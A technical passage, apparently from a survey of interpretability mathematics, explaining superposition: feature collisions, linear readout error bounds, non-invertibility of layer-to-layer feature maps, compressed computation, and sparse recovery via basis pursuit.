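Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how collisions work. Let the feature directions be unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

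The three directions sum to zero, so W sends (1, 1, 1) to zero. The null space has one dimension, so it contains only the multiples of (1, 1, 1). W therefore sends two feature vectors to the same point exactly when adding the same number to every entry of one gives the other.

| Colliding feature vectors | Shared activation |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) | (1, 0) |
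| (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) | (1/2, √3/2) |

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) use the same three directions to represent amounts of red, green and blue. A dark red, (1/3, 0, 0), has the same activation as a medium salmon, (1, 2/3, 2/3). Black, white and every grey map to zero.

The collisions disappear if feature values cannot be negative and at least one of the three must be zero. Adding the same positive amount to every entry would make all three features active, and subtracting it would make the zero negative. More generally, sparsity can make the feature vector unique. If features can take negative values, a limit of two active features no longer rules out collisions in this example, because (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) still collide. A limit of one active feature does rule them out.

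### What the pseudoinverse returns

The pseudoinverse, W⁺, is the standard way to pick one of the infinitely many feature vectors compatible with h. Multiplying h by W⁺ gives the one with the smallest sum of squared entries. When W has rank m, W⁺ = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹.

For the three directions, WWᵀ is 3/2 times the identity, so W⁺ = (2/3)Wᵀ. If the true feature vector is (1, 0, 0), the pseudoinverse gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). This vector produces the correct activation, (1, 0), and its squared length is 2/3, compared with 1 for the true vector. But all three of its entries are nonzero, two of them negative, when only one feature is active.

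The pseudoinverse minimizes the sum of the squared feature values, which favors several small values over one large one. It therefore spreads a feature's value over every feature whose direction helps to produce the same activation. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, and directions spread evenly, a single active feature with value 1 is recovered as about 0.1. The other 9,999 values, which should all be zero, have a typical size of 0.003. The active feature still stands out in this case, so the result contains useful evidence, but almost all of its nonzero values belong to inactive features.

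This problem is familiar from signal processing. In *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001) built a signal from a single element of a large dictionary of waveforms, but the pseudoinverse represented it as a combination of many elements. In *Making Do with Less*, Bryan and Leise (2013) give an example with 100 coins, three of them counterfeit, and 20 weighings of random subsets. The solution with the smallest Euclidean norm agreed with all 20 weighings but gave most of the coins the wrong weight. Without knowing that counterfeits are rare, one could not rule out this solution from the weighings.

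### How much error a linear readout must leave

The pseudoinverse is one example of a linear readout, which multiplies h by a fixed n × m matrix R. Any such readout estimates z as Mz, where M = RW. If the features are uncorrelated and each has mean zero and variance 1, the expected total squared error is the sum of the squared entries of M − I.

Because M has rank at most m, it sends at least n − m perpendicular unit vectors to zero. M − I turns each of these vectors into its negative, which still has length 1. The sum of a matrix's squared entries equals the sum of the squared lengths it produces from a full set of perpendicular unit vectors. Therefore:

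total squared error ≥ n − m

If W has rank m, the pseudoinverse reaches this limit. It is therefore the best linear readout by average squared error, even though it gives the wrong kind of answer for sparse features.

With ten times as many features as dimensions, a linear readout leaves at least 90 percent of the features' variance unexplained. The argument does not require equal variances. If we rescale every feature to variance 1 and adjust its direction to compensate, the same proof shows that the fractions of variance explained sum to at most m across all features. Sparsity does not loosen this limit, because the proof uses only variances and correlations.

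This limit does not always apply to correlated features. If they vary in at most m independent ways, a linear readout can be exact, as the previous section explained. More generally, Prieto and colleagues show that the smallest error possible with any choice of directions is the variance not captured by the m largest principal components. For uncorrelated features of variance 1, this is again n − m.

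The limit also applies only to linear readouts, and it can make a linear readout look worse than it is. A feature that equals 1 on one token in a thousand and 0 otherwise has a variance of about 0.001. An error of 0.03 on every token would give a mean squared error of about 90 percent of that variance, yet 1 and 0 would still be easy to tell apart. The limit does not determine how many dimensions a linear readout needs to keep every error small.

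Many interpretability methods read a feature along its own direction, by taking the inner product of h with wᵢ. In that case R = Wᵀ and M = WᵀW. If the directions have unit length, the diagonal entries of M are all 1, so the error consists entirely of squared overlaps between different directions. M has at most m non-zero eigenvalues, and they add up to n, the sum of the diagonal. Their squares have the smallest possible sum when all m equal n/m, which gives n²/m. This is also the smallest possible sum of the squared entries of M. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal gives:

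total squared error ≥ n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m

When n features are compressed into m dimensions, the lowest possible error from reading each feature along its own direction is n/m times the lowest possible error for linear readouts in general. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane reach both limits, with a total squared error of 1.5 when read along the directions themselves and 1 when read with the pseudoinverse. Once n exceeds 2m, reading along the feature directions gives a larger average squared error than guessing zero for every feature.

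The feature directions are still good directions to read along. When the total overlap is as small as possible, the pseudoinverse is (m/n)Wᵀ, which reads along the same directions and shrinks every result by the same factor, reducing both interference and signal. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) prove in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that n(n − m)/m is the lower limit on total interference for any linear readout that returns 1 when a feature has value 1 and no others are active. Choosing separate reading directions cannot reduce interference below this limit without giving up that calibration.

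Directions need no special arrangement to come close to the calibrated limit. Borobia and colleagues found that random directions come within 0.05 percent of it if the readout is the best one for those directions. The 40 published dictionaries they measured, from sparse autoencoders and the output matrices of MLP layers, were 0.55 to 20 percent above the limit. A dictionary that comes close to the limit is therefore not evidence that training has packed its features efficiently.

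### The Welch bound

The same calculation limits how small the largest overlap can be. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs of directions, and their squared overlaps add up to at least n(n − m)/m. The largest squared overlap is at least the average, so for unit directions:

largest |wᵢ · wⱼ| ≥ √( (n − m) / (m(n − 1)) )

The Welch bound is a lower limit on the largest overlap among n unit vectors in m dimensions. When n is much larger than m, it is about 1/√m. Random directions already have overlaps of about that size, so arranging them carefully can shrink the largest overlaps but not the typical one by much. A wide layer can still hold exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions, because that result allows overlaps up to a fixed tolerance, such as 0.1, which is well above 1/√m when m is large.

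The largest overlap equals the Welch bound only if all pairs overlap equally and WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity. According to *A Delsarte-Style Proof of the Bukh-Cox Bound* (2019), such arrangements exist for some values of n and m but never when n exceeds m². The pentagon from the five-feature experiment has the smallest possible total overlap, but its largest overlap is 0.81, while the Welch bound is 0.61. No five directions in a plane can have a largest overlap below 0.81.

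Meeting the bound does not guarantee that the feature values can be recovered. The three directions at 120 degrees meet it exactly, with every overlap equal to −1/2, but the projection still maps (1, 1, 1) to zero, the same activation it gives for (0, 0, 0).

### Lost information, weak readouts and rare collisions

Saying that superposition "loses" information can mean that no readout can recover the features, that no linear readout can, or that some readout makes errors on a few inputs. An example from Shi and colleagues shows how these meanings differ. Two features, z₁ and z₂, point in opposite directions along a line, so the activation is h = z₁ − z₂. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

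The activation h is zero when both features are active and also when neither is. Both cases occur, so no readout of h can tell them apart, however much computation it uses. Only evidence from elsewhere, such as another layer or token position, could help. In a real layer, where the remainder e is not zero, feature vectors that produce nearly equal activations can be just as hard to tell apart.

On all other inputs, both features can be recovered from h, since applying ReLU to h gives z₁ and applying it to −h gives z₂. But the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are, because a linear map cannot use this rule. With the three directions at 120 degrees, a linear readout that was correct for each feature alone would also have to return (1, 1, 1) for their sum. This is impossible because the activation for that sum is zero, and a linear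 map sends zero to zero. A nonlinear rule that applies the pseudoinverse and then subtracts the smallest of the three results from all of them recovers every non-negative feature vector that has at least one zero.

Comparisons between networks can go wrong in the same way. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa et al., 2026) considers two networks with identical features but unrelated random dictionaries. Standard linear measures of similarity between their activations fall to about m/n when the number of dimensions, m, is much smaller than the number of features, n. Both sets of activations may still determine the same sparse features, so a low score does not show that the networks represent different things. When the researchers first recovered the features with a trained nonlinear readout, a linear-regression score rose to nearly 1.

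Average error can be small even when some information is permanently lost. If p is 0.01 in the example with opposite directions, both features are active on one input in 10,000, and the ReLU readout explains about 99 percent of each feature's variance. Elhage and colleagues make a similar argument about their toy networks. They split the training loss by the number of active features and note that inputs with zero or one active feature dominate when features are sparse enough.

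That argument does not directly apply to a layer with so many features that many are active at once, even though each is rare. A low average error then depends on the interference from many features mostly cancelling out. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that this can happen. For yes-or-no features with suitable directions, a ReLU readout can identify all the active features on nearly every random input, even when the layer has too many features for the readout to succeed on every input. The readout's failures are not necessarily collisions, so a stronger readout might succeed on those inputs.

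## Why the map from one layer's features to the next has no general inverse

To explain a model's behaviour, researchers need to follow features from layer to layer as well as read them at a single layer. No method can, in general, work backwards from the features at one layer to the earlier features that produced them. One layer's features affect the next only through the m numbers of an activation. Different inputs can produce the same activation, and the operations inside a layer usually give the same result for some inputs whose activations differed.

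### The feature-level map

Let z be the feature vector at one layer, with n entries, and let z′ be the feature vector at the next, with n′ entries. For simplicity, take the remainder e to be zero and hold the activations at other token positions fixed. The feature-level map, F, then has three steps:

1. Compress the features into an activation: h = Wz.
2. Apply the layer: h′ = f(h).
3. Recover the next layer's features with a readout: z′ = R(h′).

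Combining the three steps gives F(z) = R(f(Wz)). The model computes only f, while W and R depend on the dictionaries and on the researcher's choice of readout, so the same layer can have different feature-level maps.

Feature vectors that W maps to the same activation also have the same z′, whatever the layer and the readout do.

Linearising the map reveals a limit on its outputs too. For a small change Δz in the features, the change in z′ is approximately

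Δz′ ≈ J_R J_f W Δz

where J_f is the m × m matrix of the layer's derivatives and J_R is the n′ × m matrix of the readout's derivatives. The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of any of its factors, so it is at most m. An inverse on all n features would need rank n. With 10,000 features at each layer and 4,096 dimensions, the later features can respond to small changes in at most 4,096 independent ways.

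This argument rules out an inverse defined on all feature vectors, but not one restricted to sparse vectors. If only k features are active and k is below m, small changes in their values involve only k columns of W. These changes can be told apart if the k columns are linearly independent, which a rank of m allows.

### A layer that does nothing

The simplest layer returns its input unchanged, so f(h) = h. Its feature-level map ought to be the identity. Suppose that both layers store three features along the directions 120 degrees apart from the previous section, and that we read each feature along its own direction. The readout is then Wᵀ, and F(z) = WᵀWz, where WᵀW has the rows

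(1, −1/2, −1/2), (−1/2, 1, −1/2), (−1/2, −1/2, 1)

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0, 1.5 and 1.5. It maps three equally active features, such as (1, 1, 1), to zero and multiplies differences between features, such as (1, −1, 0), by 1.5. It maps a single active feature, (1, 0, 0), to (1, −1/2, −1/2). The layer contains no circuit, but someone who saw only the matrix might conclude that it has one in which each feature suppresses the other two.

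The error grows if we chain such maps. Multiplying WᵀW by itself gives 1.5 times WᵀW, so after ten layers that leave the activation unchanged, (1, 0, 0) becomes roughly (38, −19, −19). Reading with the pseudoinverse avoids this growth because it replaces the eigenvalues of 1.5 with 1, but it still spreads one feature's value over all three.

With the nonlinear readout from the previous section, F maps every non-negative feature vector with at least one zero to itself. So whether the feature-level map has an inverse can depend entirely on the readout and on which feature vectors we allow.

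### Merging that compression does not cause

Layers that compute new features merge some inputs, giving them the same output, even when every feature has its own dimension. Logical operations are the clearest case. The AND of two yes-or-no features is 0 for three of the four possible inputs, and their OR is 1 for three of the four. Even a layer that outputs both cannot distinguish an input with only the first feature from one with only the second. This merging is often useful. For example, a layer that detects French cities by taking the OR of Paris, Lyon and Marseille has to give the same output for all three.

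The standard components of a transformer can also map different inputs to the same or nearly the same output. ReLU turns both −1 and −5 into zero. GELU, a smooth alternative, falls to about −0.17 as its input drops below zero and then rises back towards zero, so each output between that minimum and zero comes from two inputs. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of an activation's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so h and 2h give almost exactly the same result.

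Attention causes a different problem because it brings in information from other token positions, so z′ at one position is not a function of z at that position alone. z′ across all positions is a function of z across all positions, but this function has no general inverse, since an attention head outputs a weighted average and many sets of vectors have the same average.

The number of features can also change between layers. If the next layer has fewer features, no linear map from z to z′ can be one-to-one. If it has more, there are values of z′ that no z maps to. For example, if a layer adds a feature for the AND of two others, no input produces a vector in which the AND is active but the other two are not.

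The residual stream works against much of this merging, because it carries the old activation forward:

h′ = h + g(h)

If a layer writes the AND of two features along a new direction, the original two can remain in the residual stream, and we can recover the input by ignoring the AND. Most current models also normalise only the copy of the stream that a layer takes as input, so the stream itself keeps its scale.

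If the outputs of g for any two different activations are closer together than the activations themselves, then adding g(h) to h keeps different activations different. If h₁ and h₂ were different but led to the same h′, then h₁ − h₂ would equal g(h₂) − g(h₁), which is impossible because g(h₂) − g(h₁) is shorter. But a trained layer need not meet this condition. A layer can erase a feature by writing its negative into the stream, and this may be useful because old features interfere with new ones in a stream of fixed width.

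### When an inverse exists on a restricted set

Let S be the set of feature vectors that we allow, such as those with at most k active features. The feature-level map has an inverse on S if three conditions hold:

- W gives every feature vector in S a different activation.
- The layer gives each of those activations a different output.
- The readout correctly recovers z′ from each of those outputs.

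We can then work backwards from z′ to h′, from h′ to h and from h to z.

The three-direction code shows how the second condition can fail on its own. If at most one feature is active and its value is positive, compression loses nothing. But a layer that applies ReLU to both coordinates of h sends the third direction, (−1/2, −√3/2), to (0, 0), so its output is the same for every value of the third feature as when no feature is active. If the layer instead adds ReLU(h) to h, it doubles positive coordinates and leaves negative ones unchanged, so different inputs still give different outputs.

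Even when an inverse exists, it may be too sensitive to use. If two allowed feature vectors lead to outputs that differ by 0.001, a remainder of 0.01 is enough to obscure which vector produced the output. The inverse also applies only to values of z′ that some vector in S produces, so it may not apply to a z′ that a researcher has edited by hand.

### Distinct prompts have distinct activations

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) seems to contradict this. It proves that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token position. The theorem covers standard decoder-only transformers, the kind used in most language models, with a finite vocabulary and a limit on prompt length. It assumes that training starts from parameters drawn from a continuous distribution and takes a finite number of gradient descent steps.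 Every component must also be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near each point, which is true of GELU but not ReLU.

Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between the prompts' activations as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing parameters that give the two prompts different activations. A randomly initialised model therefore gives the prompts different activations with probability one. They also show that gradient descent cannot map a region of parameter space that has volume into a set that has none, so the result still holds after training.

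They also searched for collisions in trained models. They compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They then appended every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations. They counted more than 343 billion pairs per model in this test and again found no collisions.

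*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extended the argument to each layer separately and found no collisions among sampled prompts in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models. Rounding the activations to 8 bits also caused no collisions, but rounding them to 4 bits caused a few, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they rounded the weights to 4 bits instead. These results are compatible because rounding activations merges nearby values directly, while rounding weights only changes the function the model computes.

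The theorem concerns a finite set of prompts, so it does not invert the feature-level map. One dimension is enough to keep a finite set of points distinct. If we gave every possible prompt a random real number, the numbers would almost surely all differ. But feature values can vary continuously, and no smooth map into fewer than n dimensions can keep all combinations of n such values distinct. Nikolaou and colleagues likewise note that individual transformer components are many-to-one on vectors, and they state their result only for prompts.

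If a later activation h′ came from a prompt, the theorem means we can in principle identify the prompt, run the model on it again and record the earlier activation h. We would still have to recover the features z from h, which is the problem we started with. Distinct activations also do not imply distinct features, because two prompts could have identical feature vectors and differ only in the remainder e.

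The method also fails on activations that researchers have edited. Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves, under similar assumptions, that a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt's activation. Even a vector designed to reproduce another prompt's activation at one position almost surely fails to match that prompt's activation at the next position. Researchers test features by changing their values, so the resulting activations generally match no prompt.

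Even when the information is present, it may be hard to extract. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt one token at a time by trying candidate tokens and comparing the resulting activations with the recorded ones. In GPT-2 Small, it exactly recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts, taking an average of 28 seconds each. The algorithm needs the model's weights and the activation at every position.

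Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained decoders on a harder task, reconstructing inputs of up to 512 tokens from only the final activation at the last position. For a transformer trained to predict the next token, the decoder identified 5.0 percent of the tokens, barely more than the 4.7 percent for an untrained transformer. So although an activation can in theory identify its prompt, the trained decoder recovered almost none of it.

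### How a layer computes with compressed features

If features share dimensions, a layer has to compute new features from a mixture of old ones. Shi and colleagues describe how some neurons do this together in a toy network that learned to output the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂/2) and sends half of its value to the first output and twice its value to the second. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the neuron's value is 2. The first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives 4 when it should receive 0. Another neuron, also active in this case, subtracts more than 4 from the second output, and a final ReLU turns the negative result into zero. When x₂ is −1 and x₁ is 0, the first neuron gives the second output its correct value of 1 and adds an error of only 1/4 to the first.

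In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed how a layer could share neurons on a much larger scale to compute the AND of every pair of n yes-or-no features. The obvious circuit uses one neuron per pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only when both features are active. Their circuit instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it an offset of −1, so it is active when at least two features in its subset are. To read the AND of a particular pair, one averages the neurons connected to both features.

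For example, suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron is connected to each feature with probability 0.1. About 100 neurons are connected to both features in any pair. If only those two features are active, all 100 neurons have the value 1, so their average is 1. If one of the two is active along with an unrelated feature, only about 10 of the 100 neurons are connected to both active features, and the average is about 0.1. If two unrelated features are active, the average is about 0.01. The layer computes 499,500 ANDs, one for each pair of features, and the correct answers can be distinguished from the interference as long as few features are active.

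Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the required width grows only as a power of log n, where n is the number of features, when each input feature has its own coordinate. When the input features share dimensions, the width grows roughly as √n. These results describe growth for very large n and are not practical estimates of size. Shi and colleagues point out that the first bound contains the eighth power of a logarithm, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

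The all-pairs task is unusually favourable because it never changes. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) instead ask how wide a network must be to compute any possible list of n′ ANDs when only its parameters can change. Choosing n′ ANDs from N possible pairs takes about n′ log₂ N bits, and a network of width m has on the order of m² weights to store them. The width must therefore grow at least as fast as √(n′ log n′), which gives the limit of about m²/log m computed features described earlier.

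Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit. It uses on the order of √n′ · log n′ neurons and gives exact answers when the number of active inputs has a fixed bound. Squaring the number of ANDs to compute roughly squares the width needed, whereas squaring the number of features to store roughly doubles it.

### Errors that build up over layers

A deep network has to repeat such computations, and small errors can grow quickly. If each active feature is read as 0.9 instead of 1, the AND of two of them is ReLU(0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.8. Combining two such results in the next layer gives 0.6, and doing so again gives 0.2. By the fourth layer, the result is 0 when it should be 1.

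A feature that is merely detectable may be of little use to later layers. A feature is linearly separable if a flat boundary divides the activations with the feature from those without it. Hänni and colleagues prove that two features can each be linearly separable even though no MLP layer can make their AND linearly separable. They therefore require a readout to come within a small error of the correct value on every input.

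For deep networks, they place an error-correcting layer after each computing layer to round noisy values back towards 0 or 1 and encode them again. With this design, a network of width m can imitate a circuit with roughly m^1.5 features per layer, for all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the published argument is a proof sketch. Adler and Shavit's construction avoids the noise by giving exact results at every layer.

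Error correction is many-to-one because it sends activations that represent, for example, 0.9 and 1.1 to the same output. This removes the differences that an exact inverse would need. A network that computes reliably with compressed features may therefore need to merge nearby activations, even if it keeps all the clean feature vectors apart.

Some evidence suggests that language models do this. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments by Heimersheim and Mendel on GPT-2 Small, in which changes to an activation had little effect on the output until they passed a certain size. They call this weak evidence, and other mechanisms could make a model insensitive to small changes. Borobia and colleagues cite later perturbation experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim as evidence that some of this correction in large language models is specific to features.

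### The dispute over compressed computation

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training might not produce them. In 2025, Braun and colleagues reported the 50-neuron network described earlier, which seemed to compute 100 ReLUs because it beat a simple baseline that computed only 50.

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the unintended mixture in the network's training target to a path that carried the inputs around the neurons. The network stored its 100 inputs along random directions in 1,000 dimensions and read them back along the same directions. Because these directions overlapped, the path mixed a little of each input into the others and returned WᵀWx instead of x, like the idle layer above. The target was ReLU(x) + x, so the neurons had to produce ReLU(x) plus a correction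 for this mixing, (I − WᵀW)x.

On sparse inputs, the network's advantage over the baseline disappeared without the mixing term and grew with the size of the term, up to a point. A network trained with mixing also lost its advantage as soon as Bhagat and colleagues trained it further on clean targets. They did not fully explain how the trained network works, but these results are strong evidence that its low error came from the mixing and not from computing 100 ReLUs.

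Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then trained a version without the extra path. Trained on squared error, the network computed only half of the features. Trained on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well, and the simple baseline's loss was about 28 times as high as the network's. Each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features.

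To test whether the choice of neurons identified the feature, they took the activation values that one feature produced and placed them on another feature's neurons. The network's largest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tried. This is good evidence of shared computation in that network, and the pattern resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. But the task has only one layer, and each output depends on a single input. Language models aren't trained with either of these losses, so it is unclear which of the two solutions they would learn.

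Other trained networks have learned different solutions. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a small network trained on the all-pairs AND task, where the theoretical construction uses sparse connections. Adler and Shavit, however, cite later work in which small trained networks developed the kind of routing their construction uses. Training can evidently produce computation in superposition, but the theory does not yet predict its form.

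### Tracing features across layers

Researchers can trace features backwards on a recorded input without an inverse. They save the activations at every layer, then estimate each layer's features and how much each earlier feature contributed to a later one. The lack of an inverse matters when they want to know everything that could have activated a feature, or want a description of the model that holds for all inputs.

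One approach is to compute a weight between every pair of features from the model's weights and the feature directions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, show why such weights can mislead. They define an interference weight as the difference between a connection's observed weight and its ideal weight. For an idle layer, each feature should have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to the others, so the weights of −1/2 in the three-direction example are entirely interference.

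Olah and colleagues trained a small network to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions, then trained it again from a different random start. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In this simple case, the real weights were also easy to recognise by their size. In a network that approximated a more complicated set of connections among 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would have removed some real ones.

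A more reliable test is to remove each weight and measure whether the network gets worse. This is impractical for large models, since ten million features would have 100 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues found that measures that need less computation, such as a weight's average effect, could help identify the important weights in toy networks, but they describe their results as preliminary. Interference weights affect the model's output, so they can't be dismissed as measurement error. Some researchers suspect that they help cause adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that produce large mistakes.

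Studying one input at a time reduces the problem of interference between features. Suppose a million features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The squared interference weights into one feature add up to about 244, compared with 1 for its weight to itself. But if only 50 features are active on a given input, only 50 of those weights matter, and their squares add up to about 0.012. Attribution graphs use this reduction by showing how the active features on one input contributed to the model's output. Olah and colleagues say avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying such graphs, even though each graph explains only one input.

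Attribution graphs often rely on transcoders, which are wide, sparsely active networks trained to imitate an MLP layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how a transcoder computes a sparse code from the MLP's input and uses it to predict the MLP's output. The transcoders in that work have 163,840 coordinates, or latents. A sparse autoencoder instead reconstructs the activation it receives. Because a transcoder only has to predict the MLP's output, it can give two inputs the same code if the MLP produces the same output for both, and it doesn't have to recover the original features.

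Dunefsky (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders. They also simplify tracing. If latent i writes along the direction dᵢ and a later latent j reads along eⱼ, then, apart from normalisation, the direct contribution of one to the other is

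aᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where aᵢ is the value of latent i on the current input. The inner product is the same for every input, so researchers can examine it separately from any one example. It is also a weight between two features, however, and so can contain interference.

A cross-layer transcoder reads the input of one MLP and predicts its contribution to the outputs of all later MLPs. This can shorten long chains of similar features, but it also lets the transcoder skip steps that the model takes. If the model computes a result in two stages, the transcoder might predict the final result directly from the first layer and omit the intermediate feature. A good prediction therefore does not establish that the circuit is correct. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many features in ordinary transcoders are really the MLP's own neurons.

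Crosscoders avoid mapping one layer's features to another's by fitting a single sparse code to several layers at once. Each layer has its own dictionary, but all the layers share the same feature values:

h⁽¹⁾ ≈ W⁽¹⁾z, h⁽²⁾ ≈ W⁽²⁾z, and so on

A crosscoder can represent a feature that the residual stream carries through 16 layers as one latent with 16 directions, instead of 16 latents that researchers have to match up. This suits features that persist or rotate gradually, and a feature absent from the early layers can have a zero direction there. But because the layers share one code, a crosscoder does not describe how the model computes a new feature from older ones, so researchers still have to examine the layers in between to find that out.

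## When sparsity makes the features recoverable

Infinitely many feature vectors can produce the same activation, but in nearly all of them most features are active. If we know that only a few features are active, we can rule those out, and sometimes a single candidate remains. If we know the dictionary W exactly and assume for now that the remainder e is zero, we can use linear algebra to work out when h determines z. Finding z in a reasonable amount of time requires stronger conditions.

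### When only one sparse vector fits

A feature vector is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are non-zero. Cohen, Dahmen and DeVore (2009), in *Compressed Sensing and Best k-Term Approximation*, prove that different k-sparse vectors always produce different activations if and only if every set of 2k columns of W is linearly independent.

To prove this, suppose any 2k columns are independent, and two k-sparse vectors z and z′ have the same activation. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, and W sends it to zero. Those entries are then the coefficients of a combination of at most 2k columns that adds up to zero. Since these columns are independent, every coefficient must be zero, so z = z′. Conversely, suppose some 2k columns are dependent. Then some non-zero vector v uses only those columns and has Wv = 0. Let a contain the entries of v for k of those columns, and let b contain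 the entries for the other k with their signs reversed, with zeros everywhere else in both vectors. Then v = a − b, so a and b are different k-sparse vectors with the same activation.

Any two of the three directions at 120 degrees are independent, but all three sum to zero. When values can have either sign, the theorem therefore guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1.

If values can't be negative, two active features can also be recovered in this example, as we saw earlier. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) shows that for random matrices of zeros and ones, a sufficiently sparse non-negative vector is typically the only non-negative solution, sparse or not, so there is no need to look for a sparse one. This fails if the directions add up to zero under some non-negative weights that aren't all zero, because adding those weights to any solution gives another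 solution. Such weights exist for the three directions in our example and, almost certainly, for a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions. In those cases non-negativity helps only in combination with sparsity.

In *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling*, Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) state the uniqueness condition using the spark of W, which is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns. Any solution with fewer than spark/2 active features must be the sparsest one. In m dimensions, the spark is at most m + 1, and a matrix of independent Gaussian entries reaches this maximum with probability one. With such a dictionary in 4,096 dimensions, no two feature vectors with up to 2,048 active features each produce the same activation.

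A unique solution can still be of little practical use. Cohen and colleagues point out that 2k dimensions are enough to guarantee uniqueness for any number of features, if at most k are active at once. Each feature gets a different positive number x and the direction (1, x, x², …, x²ᵏ⁻¹). Any 2k of these directions are linearly independent, so 200 dimensions could hold a million features with 100 active at once. But many of the directions would be almost parallel, and a tiny error in h could completely change the recovered features.

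The other obstacle is searching for the active features. If 100 out of a million features are active, there are about 10⁴⁴² possible sets to try. Finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every dictionary and activation.

### Basis pursuit

Basis pursuit avoids this search by changing what it minimises. Among all vectors compatible with h, it picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum:

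minimise |z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ| subject to Wz = h

This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. The pseudoinverse minimises the sum of squares instead. Replacing a 1 with two halves cuts that sum from 1 to 1/2 but leaves the sum of absolute values at 1.

In the three-direction example, the vectors compatible with h = (1, 0) are (1 + t, t, t) for any number t. The sum of their absolute values is smallest at t = 0, so basis pursuit returns the correct vector, (1, 0, 0), whereas the pseudoinverse returned (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). If the true vector is (1, 1, 0), basis pursuit returns (0, 0, −1), which is sparser but wrong. If the values are required to be non-negative, the compatible vectors are (1 + t, 1 + t, t) with t ≥ 0, and the sum is smallest at t = 0, which gives the correct vector, (1, 1, 0).

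Any other compatible vector has the form z + v, where z is the true vector and Wv = 0. Adding v can lower the sum by at most the total absolute value of v's entries on the active features, and it raises the sum by the total absolute value of v's entries on the inactive features. Basis pursuit therefore returns z if every non-zero v in the null space of W has less than half of its total absolute value on the active features.

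### What coherence guarantees

The simplest way to check this condition uses the coherence of the dictionary, μ, which is the largest absolute inner product between two different unit feature directions. Bruckstein and colleagues prove that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Let Wv = 0. The inner product of Wv with wᵢ is vᵢ plus a sum of the other entries of v, each multiplied by an overlap of at most μ in absolute value. This inner product is zero, so |vᵢ| is at most μ times the sum of the other entries' absolute values. Each entry therefore accounts for at most a fraction μ/(1 + μ) of the sum of all the absolute values, and any k entries together account for less than half of that sum when k is below the limit.

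*Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) extended earlier work from dictionaries made of two bases to general dictionaries. For the three directions, μ is 1/2, so the condition requires k < 1.5, which agrees with the exact answer for signed values.

The same condition guarantees success for a simpler method, orthogonal matching pursuit. It picks the direction with the largest inner product with h. It then repeatedly fits h using all the directions chosen so far, subtracts that fit, and picks the direction that best matches what is left. Bruckstein and colleagues note that the two methods often perform differently in practice despite having the same guarantee, and that orthogonal matching pursuit can fail badly on some dictionaries.

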